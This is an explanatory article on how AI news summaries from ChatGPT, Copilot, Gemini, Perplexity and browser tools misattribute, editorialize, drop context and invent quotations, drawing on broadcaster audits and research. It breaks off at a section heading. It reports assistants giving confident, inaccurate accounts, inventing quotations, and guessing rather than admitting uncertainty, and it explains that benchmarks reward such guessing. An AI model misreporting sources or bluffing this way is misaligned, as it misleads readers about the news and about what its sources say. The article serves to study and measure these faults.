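# Slant and distortion in news summaries written by language models

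## What an AI news summary is and how it can mislead

An AI news summary is a short account of a news event that a language model has written from longer reports. A language model is a program that produces text word by word, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Technology companies have built these summaries into web browsers, search pages and phone notifications. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity also commonly summarize news in their answers, often after searching the web. Journalists and researchers who have checked these summaries against their sources have found missing context, shifted emphasis and claims credited to the wrong people. They have not agreed on whether the faults lean in one direction.

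Distortion here means any difference between a summary and its sources that would mislead a reader, regardless of direction. A summary has to leave out most of the source material, so an omission counts as distortion only if what remains gives a false impression.

### Three products

The simplest product condenses one article that the reader already has open. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser all offer this. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used a script to open 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in each browser and collected 41,331 summaries. Such summaries are easy to check because the baseline, the text a summary is judged against, is on the screen. An annotator read 880 summary sentences and found 144 with material that the article did not support.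 In 19 of those, the material came from elsewhere on the page, such as the title of an embedded video. Chrome in particular sometimes returned a plausible summary of an article it could not have read, because a test for human visitors was blocking the page, and the researchers excluded those summaries.

When a user asks a search assistant a question, the system runs a web search and the model writes an answer from the pages returned, usually with links. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six commercial chatbots over 14 days, all based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Over 70 percent of the errors occurred because the search found the wrong page or nothing relevant. When a model had the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. The six systems also drew on noticeably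 different pools of sources for the same events. An assistant's answer therefore has no single baseline for comparison. It may match the pages it cites and still fall short of the best reporting available.

The third product is the short digest, a sentence or two that the reader often hasn't asked for. Apple's notification summaries combine several alerts from one news app into one sentence, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. Apple switched the feature off for news in January 2025 after it produced false BBC headlines. Apple later restored it with a red warning, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines."

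Google has several digests. Its AI Overviews, which Geo News' *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026) dates to May 2024, answer a search query in prose on the results page. *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google increasingly uses them for breaking news, which AI-written answers had previously disrupted less. Discover, Google's news feed for smartphones, shows about two sentences above a row of publishers' logos. Press Gazette's *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* describes one digest shown for 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. Some of the stories were about her outfit, others about her daughter or a dig at Ben Affleck, and the digest did not fit them all.

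### How errors enter a summary

An invented story shows how a summary can go wrong. The council of Calder Bay votes 7 to 4 to cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent for two years, and the local paper, the Courier, runs 900 words on the vote. Rents in the city have risen 22 percent in three years. The mayor, Ines Varga, supports the cap and says it will "keep families in their homes". Tom Keele, who speaks for the landlords, says it will "stop building dead". A study commissioned by the council estimates that the cap could reduce new construction by up to 10 percent, but cautions that its data come from only two other cities. A model has to summarize all this in 60 words.

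Errors in an AI news summary can be sorted by task, into errors in finding sources, selecting facts, compressing, wording and attributing. Only the search for sources is really a separate operation. A language model does not choose facts in one stage and phrase them in another.

An assistant has to find the story first. If a user asks what Calder Bay decided about rents, the search may turn up a Courier article from the month before, when the proposal stood at 5 percent, or a press release from the landlords' association. The old article makes the answer wrong, while the press release leaves out Varga's side before the model starts writing. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) gives real cases of both kinds from a catalogue of errors that journalists at public broadcasters in 18 countries identified. A Copilot answer on bird flu included the claim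 that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC page from 2006. A Gemini answer on how long Vladimir Putin had been president relied on two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland, and it left out the two constitutional changes that had kept him in office.

Once the model has the right article, it keeps a few facts and discards the rest. The typical fault at this stage is dropped context, the omission of facts or viewpoints without which a true statement misleads. A summary that includes Varga's quotation but not Keele's favours the cap, and one that keeps the 10 percent estimate but omits the 22 percent rise in rents favours its opponents, though every sentence in both is true. Yezza and colleagues report a ChatGPT answer with this fault. It included the claim that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, but omitted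 that, according to the source, only 29 of them had enough data to judge. A reader would conclude that climate change had intensified 11 percent of the events, when the share among those scientists could assess was 86 percent.

A statement's position in the source text can affect whether a summary includes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summaries of European Parliament debates reflected speeches in the middle of the running order less faithfully than those near the start or end. If the same is true of news articles, Keele's chances of appearing in the summary depend partly on which paragraph the reporter put him in. This effect is not political in itself, but it would become so if reporters habitually placed one side's reply halfway down.

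A summary shortens and merges the statements it keeps. "Could reduce new construction by up to 10 percent" becomes "will reduce new construction by 10 percent", and the caution about two cities disappears. The sentence "Varga and Keele said the cap would protect families but stop building" attributes both opinions to both people, when each held only one. Xia and colleagues found that merging claims often caused attribution errors, the most common fault in their hand-read sample. Attribution errors accounted for 11 of the 19 sentences that contradicted the article and 40 of the 144 that it could not confirm. Only 9 of those 163 sentences contained outright invention. Some summaries also lost qualifiers. According to one article, Donald Trump had made few attempts to win back Nikki Haley and her supporters, but according to the summary he had made none. Changing the order of events can also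 affect a story's tone. One article opened with the news that firefighters had a fire under control and only then reported when it began. The summaries began with the outbreak, and the model that scored the texts for emotion gave them a higher score for fear than the article.

Wording can introduce editorialization, which means adding words that imply a judgement not present in the cited source. A summary may call the rent cap "sweeping controls" or "long-overdue protections". In one of the broadcasters' cases, a ChatGPT answer described Trump's way of setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Digests can editorialize too. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* describes a test in which Google's software retitled an article "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at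 it Again", a phrase that was not in the article.

Framing is harder to catch. It steers how readers understand an event through selection, emphasis and wording, even where every fact is right. "Calder Bay shields tenants from steep rent rises" and "Calder Bay limits what landlords may charge" both describe the same vote correctly. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), which builds on the communication scholar Robert Entman's account of framing, gives a real example. A human-written summary reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries can fit the facts, so a check for factual errors would pass both.

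Finally, the summary has to make clear whose claims it is passing on. Misattribution means crediting a claim, quotation or opinion to a person or outlet that did not make it. For example, "According to the Courier, the cap will stop building dead" attributes a landlord's forecast to the newspaper. A Gemini answer made the same mistake when it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán. A ChatGPT answer attributed a quotation from one of Volodymyr Zelensky's ministers to Zelensky himself, although the page it cited named her correctly. A summary may also omit the attribution. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

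### Noise, slant and the sign test

Most of these errors could have helped either side in Calder Bay, so counting them is not enough to show that the summaries lean to one side. Suppose that in two cities' news feeds, 20 out of 100 summaries of the vote distort it. In the first city, 10 of the 20 favour the cap and 10 favour its opponents, while in the second the split is 16 to 4. The even split is noise, which is distortion that roughly cancels out over many summaries. The uneven split is slant, which is distortion that favours one side more often and so adds up. The favoured side gets 12 more helpful errors than the other in every 100 summaries, and 120 more in every 1,000. Noise gives neither side a general advantage, but it still does harm, because a person who reads one wrong summary gets no benefit from an opposite mistake in somebody else's.

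An uneven split can also arise by chance. The sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each error were equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. Twenty coin tosses can produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sequences. Of these, 6,196 contain 16 or more heads, and another 6,196 contain 4 or fewer. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is therefore 12,392 divided by 1,048,576, or about 1.2 percent. By convention, many researchers reject chance as the explanation when this probability is below 5 percent.

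| Split of 20 errors | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 to 10 | 100% |
| 12 to 8 | 50% |
| 14 to 6 | 12% |
| 15 to 5 | 4.1% |
| 16 to 4 | 1.2% |

The number of errors matters as much as the proportion. A small audit can easily miss a real slant. A split of 4 to 1 is as lopsided as 16 to 4, but with only five errors, chance produces a split at least that uneven 37.5 percent of the time. A very large audit can detect a slant too slight to matter. A split of 55 to 45 percent is unremarkable among 200 errors, but among 1,000, chance would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 500 tries.

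The sign test has conditions that news summaries do not always meet. It ignores errors that favour neither side, such as a wrong date. The remaining errors should be independent, and 20 summaries that repeat one model's single mistake are closer to one observation than to 20. Both sides also need equal opportunities for error. In the sample that Xia and colleagues used, 4,203 articles were negative toward Republicans and 2,136 toward Democrats. A summarizer that softened the criticism in exactly 30 percent of each group would soften about 1,261 articles in the Republicans' favour and 641 in the Democrats'. A sign test on those raw counts would show a large lean toward Republicans, even though the program treated the two parties identically. Comparing rates is therefore safer than comparing totals.

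### Systemic does not mean one-directional

Some public discussion blurs the difference between widespread errors and errors that favor one side. The best-known audit, led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found a significant issue in 45 percent of assistants' answers. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the audit set out to learn whether the known problems were "isolated or systemic". In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), its media director, Jean Philip De Tender, called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". He meant that they were not isolated incidents. They affected all four assistants in the study, in 18 countries and 14 languages. Errors would be just as systemic in this sense if they favored each side equally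 often in every country.

News coverage made this confusion more likely. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that the team behind the study saw proof that assistants "systematically distort" the news. In statistics, a systematic error is one that leans the same way each time, and the EBU did not claim in its statement that the assistants' errors did so.

There are four main answers to whether errors in summaries lean in a political direction. The first is that they don't, and Xia and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy for articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The second is that summaries favour one political side. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), which studied 20,344 American news articles, concludes that they favour the Democrats. The third is that summaries change a story's framing without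 taking a side. One example is center-collapse, the tendency of models to label or write political text as centrist when the source leans left or right, which *Left, Right, or Center* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) observed in nine models. The fourth is that the measuring method may produce the slant. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) lends some support to this possibility, because it used a different test and found too little centrist content in models' summaries rather than too much.

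## What the BBC and European broadcasters' audits found

The best-known figures on how often AI assistants distort the news come from two audits by public broadcasters. The BBC ran the first in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. It then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 21 other broadcasters on a larger audit, published in October 2025. In both, journalists read the assistants' answers and rated how serious the problems in each one were. They did not record which political side an error helped, so the audits measure how common distortion was but can't show whether it amounted to slant.

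### The BBC's first study

The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, with instructions to use BBC News sources where possible. It normally blocks the companies' software from reading its site but lifted the block for the test. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that journalists who were experts in the subjects rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, editorialization and context, among other criteria. They found a significant issue, the worst rating available, in 51 percent of the 362 answers they evaluated, and at least a minor issue in about nine in ten.

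The share of responses with a significant issue ranged from just above 40 percent for Perplexity to more than 60 percent for Gemini. Pete Archer, who leads the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found".

Some answers got facts wrong. Copilot misstated the number of prisoners the UK had released early by a factor of three. Gemini claimed that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, when it recommends vaping. Other answers had faults of tone and judgement. Gemini left it to each reader to decide whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent or guilty, although a court had convicted her. A Copilot answer about Keir Starmer's promises to voters ended by crediting him with "a comprehensive plan". Three of the answer's four citations were to BBC News, so a reader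 could have mistaken that verdict for the BBC's.

In the 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, the BBC also found eight quotations that differed from the cited page or did not appear on it. Digital Content Next (2025) reports that 34 percent of Gemini's answers mishandled BBC material, compared with 27 percent for Copilot, 17 percent for Perplexity and 15 percent for ChatGPT.

### How the international audit worked

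For the second audit, the BBC and the EBU drew up 30 core questions from real searches by news audiences. They chose the questions for which the most broadcasters had published material that an assistant could use. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. The questions included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Eighteen broadcasters translated the list and four used it in English. Some added questions about local stories, but the headline figures exclude those.

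Each question opened with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Staff typed every question into a new chat in the free version of each assistant, with the default settings, because most people probably use them that way. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants unblocked them for those weeks.

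The Finnish broadcaster Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, technical failures and absent staff reduced that to 2,709. The organizers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts and any direct quotations were right.
- **Sourcing:** whether the cited sources supported the claims.
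- **Opinion and fact:** whether a reader could tell them apart and see whose opinion it was.
- **Editorialization:** whether the answer added a judgement that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster.
- **Context:** whether a non-expert would get enough information and enough viewpoints to avoid being misled.

On each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A fault was rated significant if it would have a material effect, so a minor inaccuracy counted as "some issues" and one that could materially mislead the reader counted as "significant issues". Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that clear evidence supported every significant rating, and a central team checked again. These checks were better suited to removing unfounded complaints than to finding errors that journalists had missed.

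Parts of the design helped the assistants. The 22 organizations had to coordinate, so they set the questions well in advance. As a result, fewer questions concerned stories that were still changing, which assistants handle worse. The assistants could also read pages that many broadcasters normally block them from reading.

### How often the answers failed

The EBU found significant issues in 45 percent of answers, and at least a minor fault in 81 percent. The table breaks down the significant issues by assistant, using the counts in the report's appendix. An answer could fail on several criteria, so in each column the later rows add up to more than the first.

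| Share of answers with a significant issue | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% |
| General accuracy, quotations aside | 17% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Direct quotations, where there were any | 12% | 11% | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% |
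| Opinion given as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialization, where the broadcaster's work was a source | 6% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Gemini raised the average considerably; without it, about 34 percent of answers would have had a significant issue. It produced 483 of the 848 sourcing failures, many of which involved missing links rather than false claims. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it named a source in the text, as in "sources such as RTBF say", but linked to a different outlet or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers.

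On general accuracy, however, Gemini had the fewest significant issues. When misquotations are also counted, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of answers, and the combined rate was 20 percent. Gemini's poor overall score was therefore due far more to how it credited its sources than to inaccuracy. Copilot's weak point was context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested this was because Copilot wrote the shortest answers.

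Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant issue with it. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included a section headed "Key Quotes". The head of the Unite union had told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to the milder "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Two other quotations in the answer, one attributed to the union and one to the city council, appeared to be invented.

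Faults were most common in answers about contested and fast-moving subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, and the answers differed from country to country on whom he was targeting. The share was 46 percent for how he had calculated his tariffs and 40 percent for whether Orbán was a dictator, but only 9 percent for how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. Any slant in the errors would therefore have had the most opportunity to appear in answers to political questions.

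### Three answers in detail

In the answer that misattributed criticism of Orbán to SVT, Gemini first wrote that the question was complex and had no simple yes or no answer. It then listed points "based on SVT's reporting", including a labour law that it called a "slave law", without making clear whose phrase that was. Next it named SVT among the critics who argue that Orbán's reforms have undermined democratic institutions. In its closing summary, it included SVT among the "many commentators" who point out that he is gradually dismantling liberal democracy.

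The link attached to that last sentence led to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. The SVT page that Gemini cited was a report on protests against the labour law. Gemini had attributed the think tank's judgement to a Swedish public broadcaster with a duty of impartiality. A correct version would have named the think tank as the critic and cited SVT only for the protests. The mistake makes the case against Orbán look stronger, because a neutral broadcaster appears to endorse it, and gives his supporters a reason to distrust SVT.

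The earlier example of dropped context, ChatGPT's answer on extreme weather, was a reply to the Flemish broadcaster VRT, which had asked whether climate change was getting better. The answer left out that scientists had studied only 29 of the 219 events in detail, so a reader would suppose that 194 showed no effect of climate change. Of those 194, the scientists had studied only four in detail and found no intensification from climate change. They had not studied the other 190 in detail. The omission makes climate change look less serious than it does in the source.

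In an answer to the French-language Belgian broadcaster RTBF about Trump's tariffs, ChatGPT wrote that he had often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" in place of traditional economic analysis, and it cited RTBF as the source. RTBF had used neither adjective. Editorialization occurs when the assistant adds a verdict and the reader attributes it to the cited outlet, even if the verdict is fair. This one may well be defensible, since many economists criticized the method.

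The same question produced different faults in answers for other broadcasters. Perplexity's answer for Germany's ZDF included the claim that Trump had used "his own, politically motivated formula", a description that appeared in neither ZDF page it cited. ChatGPT's answer for Radio France ended with an unsourced paragraph on "exaggerated figures". By contrast, Copilot's answer for Radio-Canada presented the White House's account as fact. Its answer for Lithuania's LRT did not explain the calculation at all.

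### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC took part in both rounds, six months apart, so its results allow a rough comparison. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent (of 362 answers) to 37 percent (of 237), though the second figure includes the BBC's custom questions as well as the core ones. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide less than once in a thousand tries.

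The improvement was uneven. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 percent, with nearly all of the decline due to Gemini, which went from 46 to 25 percent, and Copilot. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. Copilot's sourcing failures fell from 27 to 10 percent, while Gemini's stayed at about 47 percent. Failures of context dropped from 22 to 13 percent overall, with Gemini going from 36 to 5 percent and Copilot staying at 24 percent. The steepest relative fall was in answers that confused opinion with fact, from 12 to 3 percent. Editorializing also declined, and BBC staff had the impression that fewer answers ended with an opinionated conclusion.

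The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. Free versions would normally be weaker, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the second set of questions had fewer developing stories and so was probably easier. The comparison is presented only as a rough indication of the direction of change.

### Weak points in the method

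The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since they were judging how other companies' products treated their own work. The EBU and its members used the results to press regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The report also calls for publishers to have more control over whether assistants use their content, and notes that Canada's public broadcaster is among the media groups suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one product, but they could still have judged all four too harshly.

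Still, a journalist at SVT knows what SVT reported and is well placed to notice when an assistant has changed it. The journalists also flagged errors that did not involve their own broadcaster's material. Of 464 answers with a significant general accuracy issue, 288 misreported the broadcaster's own material, and in the other 176 the journalists objected to something else. A more serious limitation is that the journalists did not rate any human-written news summaries on the same form. The audit report acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make errors of this type, but without that comparison it cannot show how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom.

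Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish company that studies press readership, repeated the EBU's audit on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with 60 questions for each. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reported a significant issue in 46 percent of answers, almost the same as the EBU's 45 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Polish test left out Copilot and included questions drawn from women's and specialist magazines, where the rates were 67 and 60 percent. For questions of the sort that national newspapers cover, the rate was 33 percent. The Polish results support the EBU's finding that serious faults were common, but not its exact figure.

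The request to use a particular broadcaster's sources is a larger problem, because ordinary users seldom type anything like it and it may have caused some of the false attributions that the journalists counted. The researchers suspected this of Gemini, which seemed to satisfy the request by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. When Perplexity was asked to use the Georgian broadcaster GPB's sources to answer whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

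The broadcasters say they included the request because they wanted to see what assistants do with their content. They add that assistants could still use other sources, and that journalists did not mark an answer down for doing so. Neither point addresses whether the request contributed to the false attributions. To test that, the broadcasters would have had to ask some of the questions without the request and compare the two sets of answers. Until someone does, the 31 percent for sourcing is best read as a result for people who ask for a named outlet. The weather answer and most of the accuracy failures do not depend on the request in the same way.

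The rate of significant issues also varied between organizations, from 26 to 67 percent across the 23 sets of about 118 answers each. If the true rate were 45 percent everywhere, about 22 of the 23 sets would fall between 36 and 54 percent, so sampling error cannot account for the spread.

Two other explanations remain, and the audit cannot separate them. The assistants may really have done worse in some languages or with some websites. English answers, for instance, were more likely to include at least one link. Or some newsrooms may have rated more strictly than others, despite the organizers' briefings, videos and worked examples. The report acknowledges that differences in strictness probably contributed, and it warns against ranking countries or languages. Each newsroom rated only its own set of answers, and the report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same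 answer. Having several newsrooms rate the same English answers would have shown how much of the range came from differences between raters.

### The companies' replies and the newer versions

The companies have said little publicly about the method. After the first study, an OpenAI spokesperson told the BBC that the company helps 300 million weekly users discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links and attribution. Reuters asked the companies about the second audit for *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025), but could report only their earlier statements. Google had invited feedback on Gemini, while OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce invented or misleading output. Perplexity's website advertised 93.9 percent factual accuracy for a "Deep Research" mode, but the broadcasters tested the free default.

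The audit tested versions that have since been replaced. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, and OpenAI had moved its free users to GPT-5 by the time the report appeared. The 45 percent figure therefore describes products from mid-2025 and should not be quoted as the current error rate.

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat round seems to have followed, probably in part because the work takes so long. Journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to review, and the authors wrote that the method would have to change before anyone could run it regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the 2025 figures were still in use in July 2026, at an EBU event held alongside a United Nations meeting on AI.

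Other tests from 2026 partly overlap with these audits. In the February test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent of multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC stories correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85 percent. In a one-day comparison in April, accuracy was 16 to 17 percent lower on average when the systems had to answer without multiple-choice options. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have raised its score slightly.

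Gemini's last place in the broadcasters' audit is largely consistent with its first place in the newer multiple-choice test, because the broadcasters marked it down chiefly for how it credited sources, which such a test does not measure. A system could answer every question correctly and still name SVT as a critic of Orbán, omit the 190 unstudied weather events or call a tariff formula flawed. The newer results are good evidence that assistants now find basic facts more reliably, but they have little to do with the faults that matter most for slant.

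*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports on chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the charity's researchers asked five assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, and the assistants resisted well-established false claims, but some answers changed from one day to the next. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, most models gave the correct number. On 4 August, however, Gemini subtracted July's arrivals from a running total up to 1 August, so its figure included the arrivals of 1 August and was slightly too high. The same question could have received the right answer on another day, so an audit that asks each question once, as the broadcasters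 did, records only one of the answers an assistant might give.

### Why the audits cannot settle the direction

For each significant issue in the international audit, a journalist recorded the criterion and described the problem in a free-text note. The form had no question about who gained from it. The BBC's first study included impartiality among its criteria, but the journalists rated only how serious the problem was, so a bad mark would show that an answer took a side but not which one. The Polish replication also gave no breakdown by direction for the 12 percent of answers it classed as biased.

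Journalists checked for editorialization, the criterion closest to slant, only in the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned their own broadcaster's content, because they were concerned about their reputation for impartiality. They found 141 significant cases. The criterion did not cover loaded phrases that an assistant added to claims from a newspaper or a party website.

The published examples show slant in both political directions. Three of the tariff answers disparaged Trump's method and one repeated his government's defence of it. Gemini's answer for Radio France used a satirical radio segment to support the claim that Musk had given a Nazi salute, while Perplexity's answer for GPB cleared him without evidence. The weather answer played down climate change. An answer for the German broadcaster ARD called "drastic and rapid" cuts in emissions necessary and attributed that view to ARD's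 news programme. In the first study, Copilot's closing line flattered a Labour prime minister.

A count of such cases would be meaningless, because the report chose them to illustrate types of error, and vivid examples were more likely to be chosen than dull ones. The questions were not balanced either. Several of those named in the report concern an accusation against a figure on the right, such as whether Orbán is a dictator or whether Musk gave a Nazi salute, and none concerns a comparable accusation against a politician on the left. An assistant that overstated every accusation equally would therefore have seemed biased against the right on this list.

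Someone could use the journalists' notes to sort the 141 cases of editorialization by the side they helped, then apply the sign test. If every case helped one side, a split of 83 to 58 would be uneven enough to reject chance at the usual 5 percent level. But many cases would help neither side, like Copilot's description of the World Cup as a "historic event", which it took from the organizers' publicity. The rest would still reflect the unbalanced questions, so a fair test would need new questions with matching accusations against both sides.

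## The view that the errors have no direction

The audits did not establish which side the errors help. One view is that they help no particular side, because AI assistants misreport politics for the same reasons they misreport sport. The search returns an old page, or the model mixes up two reports or guesses. Each fault will sometimes hurt the left and sometimes the right, so over thousands of summaries the distortion should be noise that roughly cancels out.

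This view is appealing because it explains a lot with few assumptions. When an assistant names a dead man as the current pope, nobody looks for a political motive. If the same fault leads it to name a former chancellor as the current one, there is no obvious need to look for a political motive there either.

### Old pages and mixed dates

Most of the wrong answers that Suzgun and colleagues recorded began with a failed search. A search can also return a page that is on topic but out of date. The EBU's audit report lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems.

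Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. When the broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" at the end of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer. Copilot's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. In answers to DW, ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general. When Portugal's RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again a month earlier.

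Sometimes the source was old. When asked what NATO does, Copilot relied on a 2014 article and a 2022 video about the alliance's first meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Italian broadcaster Rai said the answer would have been fine the day after that meeting. In other cases the source was current but the model misreported it. In May 2025, a Gemini answer for Radio France treated Donald Trump's return to the presidency as something that might happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Most of the model's training text probably predated the election.

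A search can also return reports on the same story from different days. Three reports on an earthquake, for example, might put the deaths at 150 on the first day, 1,000 on the second and 3,000 after a week. A careful writer uses the last figure. A model may take the death toll from the first report, the number of missing from the second and a minister's promise from the third. Every statement then matches a source, but the summary describes a situation that never existed. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles in this way. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of the answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, about the same share as for the question on Trump's trade war.

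Mixing up events can also suggest a false cause. Copilot's answer for ZDF combined Elon Musk's departure as an adviser to Trump with the dispute over his alleged Nazi salute, so the salute seemed to be the reason he left.

### Why assistants guess

A bad search would do less harm if the assistant reported that it had found nothing useful, but assistants rarely do. Of the 3,113 questions the broadcasters asked, including the local ones, the assistants declined only 17, or 0.5 percent. In the BBC's first study, the share was 3 percent. The EBU report also cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In its tests, chatbots gave no answer to 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and answered every one a year later.

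*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, traces this habit to how developers train and grade models. The explanation has two stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. It would make some errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Birthdays are the clearest case, because a model can't infer the date from a person's name. It has to learn each birthday from the text, and one mention is often too few. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent an answer for at least 20 percent of birthdays.

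The general result connects writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into true and false. Suppose that someone uses the model to sort a pile made up half of true statements and half of plausible errors. Then, approximately:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model that misclassifies 10 percent of the statements will therefore write falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. The approximation holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays (364 wrong dates for each correct one), and the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

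In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and zero from saying "I don't know", so guessing always gives it a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are alike except that Model A admits when it is unsure and Model B guesses. If both know the answers to 700 questions out of 1,000, and one guess in five is right, Model A scores 700. Model B makes 240 false statements but scores 760 and ranks first.

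Human preferences may push in the same direction. Developers also train models on the judgements of human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Guesses like these are a simple form of noise, since they are scattered across the calendar and benefit nobody.

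The broadcasters found the same confidence in answers about the news. Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two of them had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. RTP received a very similar answer in Portuguese.

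The theory applies better to an assistant whose search found nothing than to a browser condensing an open article, where the model doesn't need to remember anything. Kalai and colleagues do count contradictions of the user's own text as the same kind of error. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. But miscounting letters is quite different from leaving out a landlord's reply to a mayor. The incentive to guess can explain an invented quotation, but it explains much less about dropped context, where the model asserts nothing that it doesn't know.

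### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

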